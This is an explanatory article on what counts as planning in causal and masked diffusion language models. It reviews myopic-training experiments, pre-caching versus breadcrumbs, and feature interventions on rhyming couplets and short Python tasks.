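# What counts as planning when a language model attends to the whole output canvas

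## How causal and diffusion language models write, and what counts as later text in each

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Researchers who study planning test whether a model, while writing one word, already represents a later word, and whether that representation affects what it writes now. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the rhyme roughly determines where the target word goes and limits which words fit. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across a range of models, uses a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have already represented "rabbit" when it wrote "His" and chosen the words in between to lead up to it, or it may have written six words that suited the first line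 and found a rhyme only when it reached the end.

Haiku writes from left to right, as most large language models do. When it writes "His", the word "rabbit" is not yet in the text, so any trace of "rabbit" in the model's internal state may be a plan. Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks, read the whole row at once and can fill it in any order, so "rabbit" may already be at the end of the line when the model writes "His". In that case, a trace of "rabbit" is weak evidence of a plan, because the model can read the word in the text.

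### Causal models

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the examples here treat each word as one token. A causal model, also known as an autoregressive model, breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions. For a line of seven words the chain is

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x₇ | x₁, …, x₆)

where every factor also depends on the prompt. The network that computes these factors is a transformer, a stack of layers. After each layer every position in the text has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and the attention part of a layer lets one position draw on the hidden states of others. Causal attention restricts this: a position draws on itself and on positions to its left, never on anything to its right. The final hidden state at a position gives the prediction for the next one, so the state at "His" predicts "hunger".

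Because of that restriction, nothing the model writes afterwards can change the states at "His". Software that runs causal models therefore stores what attention needs from earlier positions instead of computing it again (key-value caching). The states at "His" help predict "hunger" immediately, and because every later position can read from earlier ones, they are still available five words later, when the model has to predict "rabbit". This makes planning possible in a model that outputs only the next token. The model may compute something early because it will help later (pre-caching), or something it computed to predict the next word may happen to help later as well (breadcrumbs).

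### Masked diffusion models

The best-known open model of the other kind is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch with 8 billion parameters. Its training works as follows. Take a text, draw a number t at random between 0 and 1, and replace each token with a mask, independently, with probability t. The network receives the damaged text and predicts the original token at every masked position. Only those positions count towards the loss:

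loss = − average of [ (1/t) × Σ log p(original token at i | damaged text) ], with the sum over masked positions i

The factor 1/t gives extra weight to texts in which few tokens are missing. Nie and colleagues cite a proof that this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a model trained to lower it is arguably a proper generative model of text.

BERT, an older model, also learned language by filling in blanks. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), the main difference is that masked diffusion varies the masking rate at random, which makes it possible to generate text with the trained model. The varying rate also matters for planning, because training covers lines with one word missing, lines with only one word left, and everything between. A canvas that shows only the final word is therefore within the range of the training examples. The network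 does not need to receive t as an input, since its predictions depend on the visible tokens and their positions.

LLaDA has no causal restriction on attention, so every position draws on those to its left and right. Nie and colleagues tested whether this has an effect using 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking models for the line that follows or precedes a given line. GPT-4o scored 82.7 on following lines and 34.3 on preceding ones, while LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4. The gap between directions is much smaller in LLaDA, partly because its score on following lines is so low. Recalling a famous line needs no planning, so the result is evidence only about direction.

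A diffusion language model starts from the prompt followed by a canvas, a row of masked positions whose length the user sets in advance. In each denoising step, the model runs a forward pass over the prompt and the whole canvas and predicts a token for every masked position. The sampler then fixes a few of these predictions and discards the rest, leaving their positions masked. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, describe the step as drawing a complete text and keeping a subset of it. In the couplet, the first step therefore already produces some word for the seventh position, though the sampler usually discards it.

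In standard diffusion models, a token stays fixed once committed, and *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) lists the inability to correct such tokens among the sources of error. Another source of error is that the sampler draws each position's token independently of the others within a step. If "starving rabbit" and "nasty habit" are both good endings, committing both words in one step can produce "starving habit". Committing one token per step avoids this mismatch. He, Welleck and Fried (2026) note in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* that this is common practice, and the examples below follow it.

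### Which position to commit

In the theory behind masked diffusion, the sampler chooses positions at random, but working systems choose them using the model's confidence. LLaDA commits the positions where the top prediction has the highest probability. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, commits those where the prediction has the lowest entropy, meaning the probability is spread over the fewest plausible words.

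These rules can order the same predictions differently. Suppose that at the fourth position of the couplet's second line the model gives "like" 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over forty words, while at the seventh it gives "rabbit" 55% and "habit" 45%. LLaDA's rule commits "like" first, because 60% is higher than 55%. Dream's rule commits the seventh position first, because the probability there is split between only two words, so the line gets its rhyme before "like". The order in which a diffusion model writes therefore depends partly on the rule for choosing which position to commit.

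Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, split an idealised diffusion model into a "predictor" that supplies tokens and a "planner" that selects positions. Their planner is a commit rule, possibly a sophisticated one, that may also reopen committed positions. The name can mislead because the planner need not represent anything about the words to come.

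The rule for choosing which positions to fill greatly affects the accuracy of LLaDA's fine-tuned version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nie and colleagues measured 72.0% accuracy when the sampler chose positions at random and 12.9% when it chose them by highest probability. The fine-tuning data had padded short answers with end-of-text tokens, so the model gave those tokens the highest probability and committed far too many of them. Accuracy rose to 73.8% when Nie and colleagues divided the canvas into blocks of 32 positions, had the model finish each block before starting the next, and applied the highest-probability rule only within each block. Placing end-of-text tokens early decides something about how the answer ends, but it hardly counts as planning.

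Block-wise decoding, also called semi-autoregressive decoding, makes a diffusion model write partly left to right. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning*, object that it gives up the freedom to write in both directions and much of the speed. LLaDA's version restricts only the order in which tokens are committed, though, and leaves attention bidirectional. A seven-word line also fits inside one block of 32 tokens, where the model can still write the last word first.

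### Models that began as causal ones

Training a diffusion language model from scratch is expensive. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) notes that earlier models trained this way mostly had 8 billion parameters or fewer and lagged behind the best causal models. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) still trained from scratch in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, building an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA with 12 trillion training tokens and bidirectional attention throughout.

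Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, saved compute by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, a causal model, and continuing training with the masked objective. Dream still predicts one position to the right, as causal models do. In LLaDA, the hidden state at a masked position predicts the token at that position. In Dream, the state at position i predicts the token at position i+1, so the state that predicts "His" is at the last token of the prompt, and the state that predicts "rabbit" is at the sixth word of the line. A trace of "rabbit" at the sixth position is therefore the output prediction itself in Dream, but in LLaDA it might be a sign of planning. Dream may also have kept some look-ahead behavior from Qwen2.5, in which case evidence of planning in Dream would not automatically apply to a model trained from scratch.

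### What survives from one step to the next

A causal model keeps its earlier hidden states, but a standard diffusion model discards its hidden states after each step. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that ordinary sampling passes only the updated tokens to the next step, which computes new hidden states. Svete and Sabharwal accordingly treat the text on the canvas as the communication channel between steps, and a narrow one, because a token holds far less information than a hidden state.

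Suppose that in a diffusion model's first step, the states at the seventh position favor "rabbit" over "habit", but the model commits only "His". That preference is lost before the second step begins. If it reappears, it is because the same network has computed it again from almost the same canvas. A causal model could instead compute the choice once, at the end of the first line, and have every later position attend to the result.

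This affects how to read one of Zhong and colleagues' measurements. They ran LLaDA on ten GSM8K problems, with 128 positions and 64 steps, and compared the final hidden states of consecutive steps. The average cosine similarity was about 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. A sampler with those settings fills about two positions per step, and a network that gets nearly the same input should give nearly the same output, so the high similarity doesn't show that an intention persists while the model writes. Zhong and colleagues' own method does give the model memory between steps, by feeding the last hidden states of one step into the first layer of the next.

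### Four meanings of "later"

In a causal model, "rabbit" comes later than "His" in four senses at once. It is further to the right in the line, and the model writes it at a later step. Any effect the states at "His" have on it passes through deeper layers than the ones that produced those states. And, at least among the written words, the choice of "rabbit" can depend on the choice of "His" but not the other way round. In a diffusion model, these four senses need not coincide.

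The simplest sense of "later" is position on the canvas, which is where a word stands in the finished line. In a diffusion model, we can't infer from a word's position when the model wrote it. He et al. describe the order in which the model commits to words as a permutation of the positions. Left to right is one of the 5,040 possible orders for a line of seven words.

A network's layers run in order within one forward pass. With bidirectional attention, a provisional guess that forms at the seventh position in one layer can reach the first position in the next layer up, before the model has committed to any text. Zhong and colleagues give some idea of when such guesses form. They applied LLaDA's output head, which turns final hidden states into word probabilities, to the states of its intermediate layers. Predictions of the final text made this way were very poor in the early layers of the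 32 and much better in the late ones, including at masked positions. If the guess at "rabbit" forms only near the top, few layers remain in which the first position could use it. However, the information might be present earlier in a form that the output head cannot decode.

The sense of "later" that matters most for planning is dependence, which the canvas does not show. When the sampler commits "rabbit" before "His", the model chooses "His" with "rabbit" already in place, so a word can depend on one to its right. But the model might have written "His" whatever the last word was. When the sampler commits two words in the same step, neither draw depends on the other, even though one word is further to the right. Finding out whether a choice depended on an earlier one takes an experiment that changes the earlier choice and checks whether the later one changes too.

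### One line in four states

The second line of the couplet, shown as a canvas of seven positions, is a standard case for the experiments and arguments that follow. A square marks a masked position. Fixing the length at seven is a simplification, since a real canvas has room for hundreds of tokens and the model fills the unused positions with end-of-text tokens.

| State | Canvas | How it came about |
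|---|---|---|
| A | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | The model has not committed anything |
| B | □ □ □ □ □ □ rabbit | The model committed the last word first |
| C | □ □ □ □ □ □ rabbit | The user put the last word there |
| D | His hunger was like □ □ □ | The model is committing words from left to right |

In state A, the first position can attend to the prompt, including "grab it", and to six masked positions. At the input to the network, those six carry no information except their place, because every masked position holds the same mask vector. They acquire content in the first attention layer, where they also attend to the prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that removing that layer's attention did unusually heavy damage compared with removing attention elsewhere. In later layers, the first position can use what the model has computed so far about the seventh. Because the model predicts such positions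 without committing them, He and colleagues call them latent tokens.

The model may not be computing very much at the seventh position. Seo and colleagues measured what a masked diffusion model predicts at the first step, at various distances from the prompt. Very frequent words, such as "the", and repetitions of the prompt were least dominant right next to the prompt and most dominant about five to ten positions away. Beyond that, frequent words alone kept roughly half of the probability. A rhyme word six places from the prompt would be at the near edge of that peak. However, their prompts were instructions, and a rhyme scheme constrains the end of a line far more tightly than a question constrains the twentieth word of its answer. The direct test would be to give LLaDA several hundred opening lines, run one denoising step, and record how much probability it assigns to rhyming words at the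 last position.

In states B and C, the first position can attend to "rabbit" from the first attention layer onwards. The two states have different histories, but given the same prompt and canvas, a standard model computes exactly the same hidden states in both, because only the tokens carry over from the previous step. Measurements on that forward pass therefore cannot distinguish a word the model chose from a word the user typed. If B involves a plan and C does not, the evidence has to come from the step in which the model committed "rabbit". Zhong and colleagues' model with memory would be an exception, since in B it would still have the hidden states from that earlier step.

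State D looks misleadingly like ordinary left-to-right writing. A causal model computes its states at "His" before "hunger" exists. The diffusion model recomputes them at every step, so in D they also depend on "hunger was like" and the three masked positions. A trace of "rabbit" at the first position could simply reflect that hungry things in couplets about carrots tend to be rabbits. To find out what was there when the model chose "His", one has to go back to the step before it committed that word, when the canvas was in state A.

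### Probes and patches

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. For the couplet, researchers might have a model write several thousand second lines, store the hidden state at the first position of each, and train the classifier to predict the line's last word. If it does better than chance on unseen lines, information about the ending is present at the first position. *ILRR* (2026), which steers diffusion models by acting on their hidden states, identifies each state by layer and position. A study of writing also has to specify the denoising step, because the state at the first position in layer 12 is a different vector at every step. A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. In state C, a probe at the first position might well recover "rabbit" simply because attention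 had copied it there from the other end of the line, which would not show whether "rabbit" influenced the choice of "His".

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, such as one whose first line ends in "grab it" and another whose first line ends in "the night". The experimenter then copies an activation from the second run into the same place in the first and lets the first run continue. If the second line now ends in "light" instead of "rabbit", the copied activation carried information the model uses. If nothing changes, the model may not use that information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. In a causal model, the patched state stays in place, and every later position can attend to it. In a standard diffusion model, it lasts for one denoising step, so the patch can affect the rest of the line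 only through what the model commits in that step, unless the experimenter reapplies it at the next.

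## Planning as work done for later tokens

Probes can recover some later words from a causal model's hidden states before the model writes them, and changing those states can change the later words. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ask whether this information comes from pre-caching or breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model does work at "His" only to help it predict "rabbit" later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the work it does at "His" to predict the next word, "hunger", also happens to help it predict "rabbit".

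Wu and colleagues call pre-caching "deliberate", in quotation marks, meaning that training has led the model to use computation for a later prediction, possibly at the expense of the present one. If planning is work done for later tokens, pre-caching counts as planning but leaving breadcrumbs does not.

### How training can reward preparation

It isn't obvious why a model trained only to predict the next token would do any work for later tokens. The loss at each position is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adds up these losses, computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would change the total, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that total.

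A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. To separate what happens at different positions, Wu and colleagues treat each position as if it had its own copy, writing θᵢ for the copy at position i and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. Because attention is causal, ℓⱼ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to j. Setting all the copies equal again turns the ordinary gradient into a double sum:

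∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, with i running from 1 to n and j from i to n

Each term measures how changing the computation at position i would affect the loss at position j. Suppose position 1 is "His", where the model predicts "hunger", and position 6 is "starving", where it predicts "rabbit". The term with i = 1 and j = 1 trains the computation at "His" to predict "hunger". The term with i = 1 and j = 6 trains the same computation to make "rabbit" easier to predict, which is possible because the model attends to the states at "His" when it processes "starving". A feature at "His" that doesn't help predict "hunger" isn't reinforced by the first term, but it can be reinforced by the second. The terms with i before j therefore create the pressure to pre-cache.

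That pressure seems to be the weaker of the two. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model, and the part with i = j was consistently larger. In a diffusion model, attention runs both ways and the sum also includes terms with j before i, so the analysis does not carry over directly.

### Myopic training

Myopic training drops the terms with i before j. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but training treats the earlier states as fixed inputs, so no position gets credit for helping a later one. Formally, a set of parameters θ̃ is myopic if no other choice of θ gives a lower value of

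Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Here θ̃ produces all the earlier states, and θ makes only the current prediction. A myopic model can use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such parameters under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. A real transformer's loss isn't shaped like that, so the proof is a reason to try myopic training on language models but doesn't guarantee that it will reach such parameters.

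The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach on the same data. It measures how much pre-caching can lower the loss.

The local myopia bonus measures how much accuracy a particular trained model loses on its current prediction by preparing for later ones. It is the amount by which the loss falls when a second set of parameters, using that model's earlier states unchanged, makes each prediction without having to prepare for later ones.

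### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should pay off. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the switch is 0, the correct output is simply xₙ. If it is 1, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

So sin(10xₙ) is never part of the answer at step n, but it may be part of the answer at any of the next ten steps. A two-layer transformer can compute sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at step n, then add up the ten precomputed sines in its second layer when the switch comes on. Without this preparation, it has to read ten raw numbers and compute all the sines at once, which is much harder for a network of that size.

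To check whether the model computed the sine early, they fitted linear probes to its hidden states. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, and the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰, so it cannot compute the sine from xₙ. A more powerful probe could, so its success would not have shown that the model had computed the sine. In models with ordinary training, the probes could not recover the sine from the input to the first layer. After the first layer they recovered sin(10xₙ) but not the sines of earlier inputs, and after the second they recovered those too.

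The losses below are divided by p so that the rows are comparable. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did barely better than answering zero, and no better at p = 1. Perhaps the most striking result is in the first row, where ordinary training still led the model to compute the sines even though nine out of ten would never be used.

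Wu and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They trained models of GPT-2's size to multiply numbers of up to five digits, and in some runs they padded each number with zeros to a length of ten. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so any other computation at that position is useful only for predicting later tokens. Padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy but lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. The researchers suspect the drop is partly because a longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

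### GPT-2 and Pythia

Preparing for later tokens may not help in the same way on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences, each cut to 64 tokens, and compared four versions.

| Version | What a position gets from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | States trained to help later predictions as well | 3.28 |
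| Myopic | States trained only for their own predictions | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | States from the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to past states | Nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model does on a typical prediction. Removing all access to past states raises the loss by 2.05, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of attending to earlier positions. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

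There was still some sign of pre-caching. On a long sample of text from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one near the start of a sequence, where there is little past to draw on, but worse later on. We would expect this if the ordinary model does some work at early tokens that helps it predict later ones.

Wu and colleagues gave Pythia models of between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters further training, either ordinary or myopic. The gap in loss between the two kinds of training also grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest model.

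This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison, because the Pythia models started from checkpoints that had already been trained normally. The measured gap could be too small if ten million short sequences of myopic training weren't enough to remove the pre-caching the models had learned, or too large if the myopic versions lost their old way of predicting and didn't have time to learn a new one. Either effect could vary with model size. Also, 2.8 billion parameters was small for a language model even in 2024.

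### Later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the Pythia comparison on larger models. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) reran myopic training in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, using four-layer models trained on simple children's stories. The average loss over ten runs was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. These models are far smaller than GPT-2, but their gap of 0.76 is about six times as large.

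If the gap depended mainly on size, it should have been close to zero here. The data were different, and training lasted only 1,000 steps, so the myopic models may have been slower to learn. The two groups also seem to have cut the gradient in different places. Before a later position can attend to an earlier state, the network multiplies that state by a set of weights. Wu and colleagues let the later loss train those weights, while Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the multiplication, so the later loss cannot train them through earlier positions. Some of the 0.76 may therefore come from the model reading earlier states poorly, rather than from those states containing too little preparation.

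*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) starts from the same double sum but changes the architecture. In a standard transformer, the states at "His" have to predict "hunger" and also be useful to later positions. The modified version inserts an extra position after each word. This position makes the prediction, and only nearby later positions can attend to it, which frees the word's own position to compute what later positions need. The change lowered the loss at every size tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

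Monea and colleagues also trained control models that had the extra position but used it for both predicting and preparing. Separating the two jobs improved on this control by about 0.02 at every model size, which suggests that predicting and preparing compete to some extent. But the benefit that grew with scale also appeared in the control, so its growth doesn't seem to support the idea that preparation matters more in larger models.

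How much a model prepares for later tokens also depends on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before the next token shares with the model's states at later tokens. In models trained on strings from a formal grammar, most of this information was shared with the next few tokens, and the amount declined steadily after that. In models trained to find paths, it stayed comparatively high for tokens much further ahead.

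### Features with no immediate use

Rofin and colleagues break the gradient down further, to explain where individual features come from. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if a perfect next-token predictor could do without it. Such a feature may still appear in a model, and they identify three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position and layer:

- The gradient can come from that position's own prediction (direct learning).
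- It can come from later predictions that use the state at that position (pre-caching).
- It can come from predictions elsewhere that do not use that state at all (circuit sharing). Every position has the same parameters, so a computation that is useful in one place will also run in others.

Circuit sharing complicates Wu and colleagues' choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A model might compute the rhyme sound of every word because doing so helps at the ends of lines. The feature would then be present at "His" even if it didn't help predict "hunger" and no later position used it. So finding a feature that doesn't help predict the next token does not show that the model computed it for later tokens.

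To attribute a feature to these sources, Rofin and colleagues train a model and fit linear probes to find the direction in its hidden states that represents the feature. They then train the model again from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order. At every step, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form, then add up the results over the run.

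They tried this on a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The model represented both kinds of square better than chance, but it represented the ones that mattered immediately better. For the others, the 95% confidence interval for direct influence was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero. The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. In this single training run, pre-caching contributed, but circuit sharing probably contributed more.

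In the children's stories, probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, and direct learning accounted for most of these features. The exception was a feature that tracked a word's position in the story, which pre-caching influenced more than direct learning did in the middle layers.

Training a large model twice is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, few of which are active at once. They removed each feature at a position where it was strongly active, then divided the change in the model's later predictions by the change in its immediate one. The resulting score is high for features that mainly affect later tokens. Features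 related to code and text structure were especially common among both the highest and the lowest scores.

They then tested whether the high-scoring features were the ones that reveal upcoming tokens. They trained a linear map to predict, from a hidden state, tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features it drew on. If pre-caching were the main source of this look-ahead, the map should have relied on high-scoring features, but the correlation between a feature's score and the map's reliance on it was negative at every distance. Features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to reading future tokens than features that are useful straight away. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

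I think this is too strong as a general conclusion, though the finding itself matters for anyone using probes.

A feature can affect later text without pointing to any particular word. One that marks an open bracket in a line of code changes the model's predictions until the bracket closes, but it is little help in guessing the token three places ahead. The test also averages over general text, looks only a few tokens ahead and misses anything that a linear map cannot read. The score describes how the finished model behaves, not what the gradient rewarded during training. Still, the result shows that information about later tokens differs from work done for them, and that finding such information is poor evidence of such work.

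### Does preparation amount to a plan?

The myopia gap is an average over a dataset, so it cannot show whether a model planned a particular line. Suppose one token in a thousand is a rhyme word, and pre-caching makes the right rhyme about seven times as likely, which lowers the loss on that token by 2. The average loss falls by only 0.002, which is far too small to notice next to GPT-2's gap of 0.12, so a model could prepare every rhyme it writes and still have a very small gap.

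A small gap is also compatible with a lot of preparation throughout the text. As Wu and colleagues point out, it shows that some model can do just as well without pre-caching, but a given model may still pre-cache. The gap is how much later predictions worsen without preparation, minus how much present predictions improve when the model doesn't have to prepare. If both are large, they can nearly cancel out. The local myopia bonus partly addresses this because it is measured on a particular trained model. At 0.02, it gives little reason to suspect that preparation makes GPT-2's present predictions much worse, although it is also an average.

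Interventions like those on Gemma 2 come closer to testing for planning in a single output. For the couplet, one could remove a feature at "His" and compare how much the prediction of the next word, "hunger", changes with how much the prediction of the later word, "rabbit", changes. This would show whether the feature matters mainly for the later word, but not whether training produced it for that reason.

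A different problem is that pre-caching doesn't require a goal. In the sine task, nothing the model outputs affects the numbers it receives next, so there is no outcome for it to bring about. It computes sines because they may be useful at later positions. A comment on the LessWrong post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly points out that in pretraining, the next input is the real next word, whatever the model predicted. Pretraining therefore rewards computing something at "His" that helps predict "rabbit", but it does not reward choosing "His" in order to make "rabbit" easier to reach. This argument covers only pretraining, because when reinforcement learning rewards a whole answer that the model has written, an early word can earn credit for what it makes possible later.

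One reply is that preparation is a part of planning worth measuring even when there is no goal. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims: that a model represents a possible future, that it uses computation to build or update that representation, and that the representation influences its choice. Each needs its own evidence. Myopic training can show that early computation helps later predictions, which a probe alone cannot show, but it does not show that a later word influenced the choice of an earlier one.

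The definition also leaves out some cases that most people would call planning. Suppose a model at "His" already represents "rabbit" as the likely end of the line. The poets it learned from chose their words to lead up to the rhyme, so knowing the rhyme helps to predict those words. For example, "hunger" is more likely if the line will end with a starving rabbit. The representation of "rabbit" is therefore useful immediately, so the terms with i = j encourage it, and myopic training would too. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, it would count as breadcrumbs, even though the model is using the end of the line to choose its beginning.

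## Planning as a goal that shapes the words before it

Planning can also be defined by what a representation does, regardless of why training produced it. A model plans, in this sense, if it represents a later word, the goal token, before writing it, and that representation changes the words leading up to it. For the couplet, the model has to represent "rabbit" early, and removing that representation has to change some of the words between "His" and the end of the line. Some of what Wu and colleagues would class as breadcrumbs therefore counts as planning under this definition.

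### The couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The main source for this account is an experiment that researchers at Anthropic published in 2025. To check how Haiku produces rhymes, they built a stand-in for the model out of features, each of which tends to represent one concept, and traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Several important ones were active at the line break after "grab it", before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise instead, combining sound and meaning only when it reached the last word.

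This kind of trace describes the stand-in, so the researchers then changed the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both versions begin with "His hunger was" and differ from the fourth word on, where the original has "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. The experiment is good evidence that the goal influenced "like", but it doesn't show that it influenced "His".

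In another test, the researchers suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They intervened at one position at a time, and the last word was affected only when they intervened at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the color suits the meadow. Some lines led up to the injected word less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. In one poem the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

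The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. *What's the plan?* adds that the evidence is a few persuasive examples that outsiders cannot reproduce because the model is closed, and that the Anthropic team did not analyze the last word of the first line. A first line that ends in "grab it" already contains the sound that the rhyme has to match.

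### Criteria for a single prediction

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test for any prompt. They examine each sparse autoencoder feature at a particular layer and position. When a feature is active, it adds a fixed direction to the hidden state. They multiply that direction by the matrix that normally converts final hidden states into word scores, which produces a ranking of the vocabulary. If a word the model writes later is near the top of the ranking, the feature is a future-token encoding for that word.

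To test whether the feature matters, they subtract a multiple of its direction at the early position and let the model write on from there. The feature has precursor influence on the later word if three things happen:

- The word that the model was about to write changes.
- At least one word between that one and the goal changes.
- The goal word no longer appears in the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as "planning". A feature that encodes the later word but affects the output only when the model is about to write that word counts as "improvisation". A feature that encodes no later word counts as "neither", even if the model needs it for grammar or layout. The verdict is "can't say" if the intervention reduces the output to nonsense or if the goal word is already in the prompt.

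One of their coding tasks shows why a word in the prompt makes planning hard to identify. The model has to pick out the tuples whose numbers are all divisible by k. It has written `for tup in tuples_list:` and then `if all(element % k`, and will next write `== 0 for element in tup)`. A feature for "for" is active before the model writes the second "for", and suppressing it changes the continuation, so the feature meets both criteria. But "for" is also in the code above, and the feature may be there because attention copied it from that line. Suppressing it could disrupt how the model reads existing code rather than how it prepares to write new code, and the intervention can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises with a diffusion model once "rabbit" appears on its canvas.

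Nainani and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B. Given the carrot couplet, the model's fine-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. The features that led to "habit" included some for the sounds at the end of "grab it" and some for compulsion, as in "had to". Features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last word. So Gemma found the same kind of rhyme as Haiku, apparently by improvising.

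The same model met the criteria on some tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with tests. One of them asks for a function that sorts a list of pairs, each made up of a school subject and a mark, by the mark. The model wrote:

```python
def subject_marks(marks):
    return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second item in a pair. The goal token is "1", which occurs nowhere in the prompt, not even among the marks in the tests. The prediction to explain is the comma after `marks`, eight tokens earlier. Nainani and colleagues found a feature at the word `sorted` that ranked "1" first among all tokens. When they suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma:

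```python
def subject_marks(marks):
    return sorted(marks)
```

The comma and the words after it are gone, and "1" never appears. The new function sorts by subject name and fails the tests. Nainani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model wrote the comma because it was going to need "1".

That reading is plausible, but the three conditions are less independent than they look. Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place left for the rest of the expression, so the first change causes the other two. The feature might also have encouraged the comma for another reason, such as responding to the word "second" in the task. One could test this by suppressing the feature, typing the comma by hand and seeing whether the model still writes `x[1]`. If it does, the feature affected the comma but not the goal.

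In another of their examples, the task is to compute a tetrahedral number, and the goal token is supposed to be "2", from the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. But the record of the run lists the suppressed token as "1", which is already in the prompt. This may be a slip, but if it isn't, the verdict under their own rule would be "can't say".

Across 60 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved, the test found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear result in the other 36. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes met the criteria for planning but planned for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it represented a minus sign as well as "2" and produced a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign corrected the formula.

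### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Searching for features in this way is slow and requires a sparse autoencoder for every model. *What's the plan?* uses a simpler method that works on any open model. It also divides planning into forward planning, which creates an early representation of some property of the goal token, and backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words before the goal. Planning succeeds only if the early representation affects whether the goal appears and the words in between make the goal more likely.

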